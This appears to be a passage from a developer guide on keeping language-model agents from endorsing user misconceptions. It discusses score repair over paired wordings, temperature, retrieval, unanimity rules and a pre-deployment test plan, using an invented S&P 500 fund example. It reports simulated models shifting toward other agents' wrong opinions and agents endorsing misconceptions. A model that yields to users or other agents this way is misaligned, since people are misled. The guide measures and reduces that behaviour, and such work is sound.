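On the scale from -100 to +100, the half-difference equals 200R - 100. For example, scores of +90 for the correct statement and +30 for the misconception correspond to probabilities of 0.95 and 0.65. These give R = 0.65 and a half-difference of +30.

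Imel and Qi also prove that this cannot increase the squared error averaged over the two wordings. Let u = q0 and v = 1 - q1, which are two estimates of the same probability, and let t be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The average error of the two estimates, minus the error of their midpoint R, is

[(u - t)² + (v - t)²] / 2 - (R - t)² = (u - v)² / 4

The right-hand side is never negative. In the example, u is 0.95, v is 0.35, and the claim is true. The squared errors are 0.0025 and 0.4225, which average 0.2125, while the squared error of R is 0.1225. The repair improves the answer for the person who asks about the misconception but makes it worse for the person who asks about the correct statement.

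The proof applies to one fixed pair of answers. In a conversation, earlier answers influence later ones, so the repaired model soon receives different inputs than the original would. Imel and Qi simulated a similar situation with groups of eight agents that could see evidence and read each other's probabilities for five rounds. The next table shows the final squared error. Always answering 0.5 would score 0.25.

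| Model | Better original wording | Other original wording | Repaired in every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.147 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.071 | 0.345 | 0.153 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.261 | 0.291 | 0.116 |

The repair beat the average of the two wordings for all three models, but beat the better wording only for Gemma. The better wording is a demanding baseline because developers usually don't know in advance which wording will do better. Reminding the model that the probabilities of two complements add up to one takes less compute than the repair, and it reduced the average error for Qwen and Llama but increased it for Gemma.

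The half-difference takes two calls and requires a true complement. It also does not correct a model that prefers the misconception. For example, scores of -10 for the correct statement and +50 for the misconception give -30, a steady but wrong position.

### A lower temperature

Lowering the temperature is free where the model allows it, but it only hides how evenly the model is split between agreeing and disagreeing. Suppose a model at a temperature of 1 agrees with a misconception in 45% of calls, and another user's wording shifts the gap between the logits for agreeing and disagreeing by 0.3 towards agreement. At a temperature of 1, the agreement rate rises to about 52%, but at a temperature of 0 the model switches from always disagreeing to always agreeing.

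| Temperature | Agrees, first wording | Agrees, second wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 52% |
| 0.2 | 27% | 62% |
| 0 | Never | Always |

At a temperature of zero, each user gets the same answer every time, but the two users get opposite answers. The answers now vary with the wording of the prompt instead of at random, and a developer who repeats only one prompt will not see this.

A low temperature also makes repeated calls less useful. In Imel and Qi's simulations at a temperature of zero, a second call with the same wording always returned the same number, so averaging the two changed nothing. Developers should therefore test at a normal temperature to find near-ties, even if they plan to deploy at a lower one.

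### Sources and withheld verdicts

Retrieving sources can supply facts that the model lacks, and it covers misconceptions that nobody has listed, but the quality of the sources matters. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) concludes that even models that can reason and search the web need material selected for the task. In finance, an agent that searches freely may find the same articles that spread the misconception.

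Even reliable evidence has uneven effects. In Imel and Qi's simulation, 31% of Qwen's updates without the source moved it towards other agents' opinions and made it less accurate, compared with 2% with the source. But the remaining errors were larger, and the average gain in accuracy was too small to distinguish from zero. On real claims, evidence mainly helped when the simulated participant started with an incorrect position. It did little to protect a correct position against misleading opinions, which is a concern for an agent that talks to people who disagree with it.

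An agent can also withhold its verdict when repeated calls disagree. The next table shows the results of giving a verdict only when five independent calls all agree.

| One call right | Gives the right verdict | Gives the wrong verdict | Gives none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | Almost never | 23% |
| 70% | 17% | 0.2% | 83% |
| 40% | 1% | 8% | 91% |
| 5% | Almost never | 77% | 23% |

The rule filters out most near-ties, which leaves the agent without a position on them. The rule also cannot distinguish the first row from the last, because a model that is reliably wrong gives answers as unanimous as those of a model that is reliably right.

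Tests on other tasks show the same problem. Althoubi reports Ding's finding that GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time on hard science questions when more than 80% of its answers agreed, although Ding's data do not include the exact model versions. Althoubi also cites Tan and colleagues, who tested a method that flags likely errors by how much repeated answers differ in meaning. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1, the method scored 0.88 for errors that varied between answers but 0.46 for errors that the model repeated every time.

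Stopping early when a few answers agree saves calls but does not make the verdict more accurate. Bahuguna accepted the leading answer if it had at least 75% of eight votes and otherwise took 64 votes. This used about a third fewer calls than taking 64 votes on every question, and accuracy was practically the same.

An agent that gives no verdict and only discusses the belief neutrally resembles the Evaluate chatbot. More than a quarter of people were more convinced of their misconception after using that chatbot. A safer reply would state the relevant facts, say which point is uncertain and link to an expert-approved source. No experiment has tested whether such a reply avoids entrenching the misconception.

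### A check before deployment

One common misconception is that all S&P 500 index funds are interchangeable. "Interchangeable" is ambiguous, so the first step is to restate the claim more precisely as "The choice of S&P 500 index fund never affects an investor's return." Its complement is "The choice of S&P 500 index fund sometimes affects an investor's return."

The developer then tests the model without a verdict in the prompt, running each of the two statements ten times with each of six wordings of the request, for a total of 120 calls. Suppose the correct statement averages +62 and the misconception +8. (All results in this example are invented.) The pair sum is +70 and the half-difference is +27, so the model agrees more strongly with the correct statement but tends to agree with both. The model agrees with the misconception in 0, 1, 2, 6, 8 and 10 of the ten runs for the six wordings.

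These counts rule out several remedies. A majority vote would give the wrong verdict for three of the six wordings, and a lower temperature would probably make the same errors more consistent. Requiring unanimity would still approve the wrong verdict for the last wording. The half-difference has the right sign, but at +27 it is too small to rely on. The developer should write the verdict into the prompt.

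The entry should state the correct position, explain that fees differ and reduce the return every year, and acknowledge that the funds own nearly the same shares. It also needs a source, a date and the approval of a second expert. The developer can check whether the model would catch a mistake by reversing the verdict in a test copy and running 20 conversations. If the model argues for the misconception in 18 of them, the expert review is practically the only safeguard.

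The next test uses the finished prompt in whole conversations. The developer writes 20 opening messages from people who hold the misconception, has some of these people object to the first reply, and runs each opening 15 times. If the agent endorses the misconception in none of the 300 conversations, its failure rate is probably below 1%, at 95% confidence. If it does so in three, the rate could be as high as 2.6%. These limits assume that failures are spread evenly over the openings. If all three came from the same opening, the agent failed in 20% of those conversations, and that opening needs attention first.

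The agent should also leave correct beliefs alone. The developer can add ten opening messages from people who are right, such as someone who compared two S&P 500 funds and chose the cheaper one, and run each message ten times. If the agent argues with the person in 6 of these 100 conversations, it is matching the entry too broadly.

The last test requires human participants, because the others measure only what the agent writes. The developer randomly assigns people who hold the misconception to talk with the agent or do an unrelated task, then counts how many become at least 5 points more convinced of it. In the MIT study, 11% became that much more convinced after an unrelated task. With about 210 people in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 11% to 21%. Detecting an increase to 16% with the same probability would take about 730 people per group.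 The developer should repeat the automated tests whenever the model version or the prompt changes.
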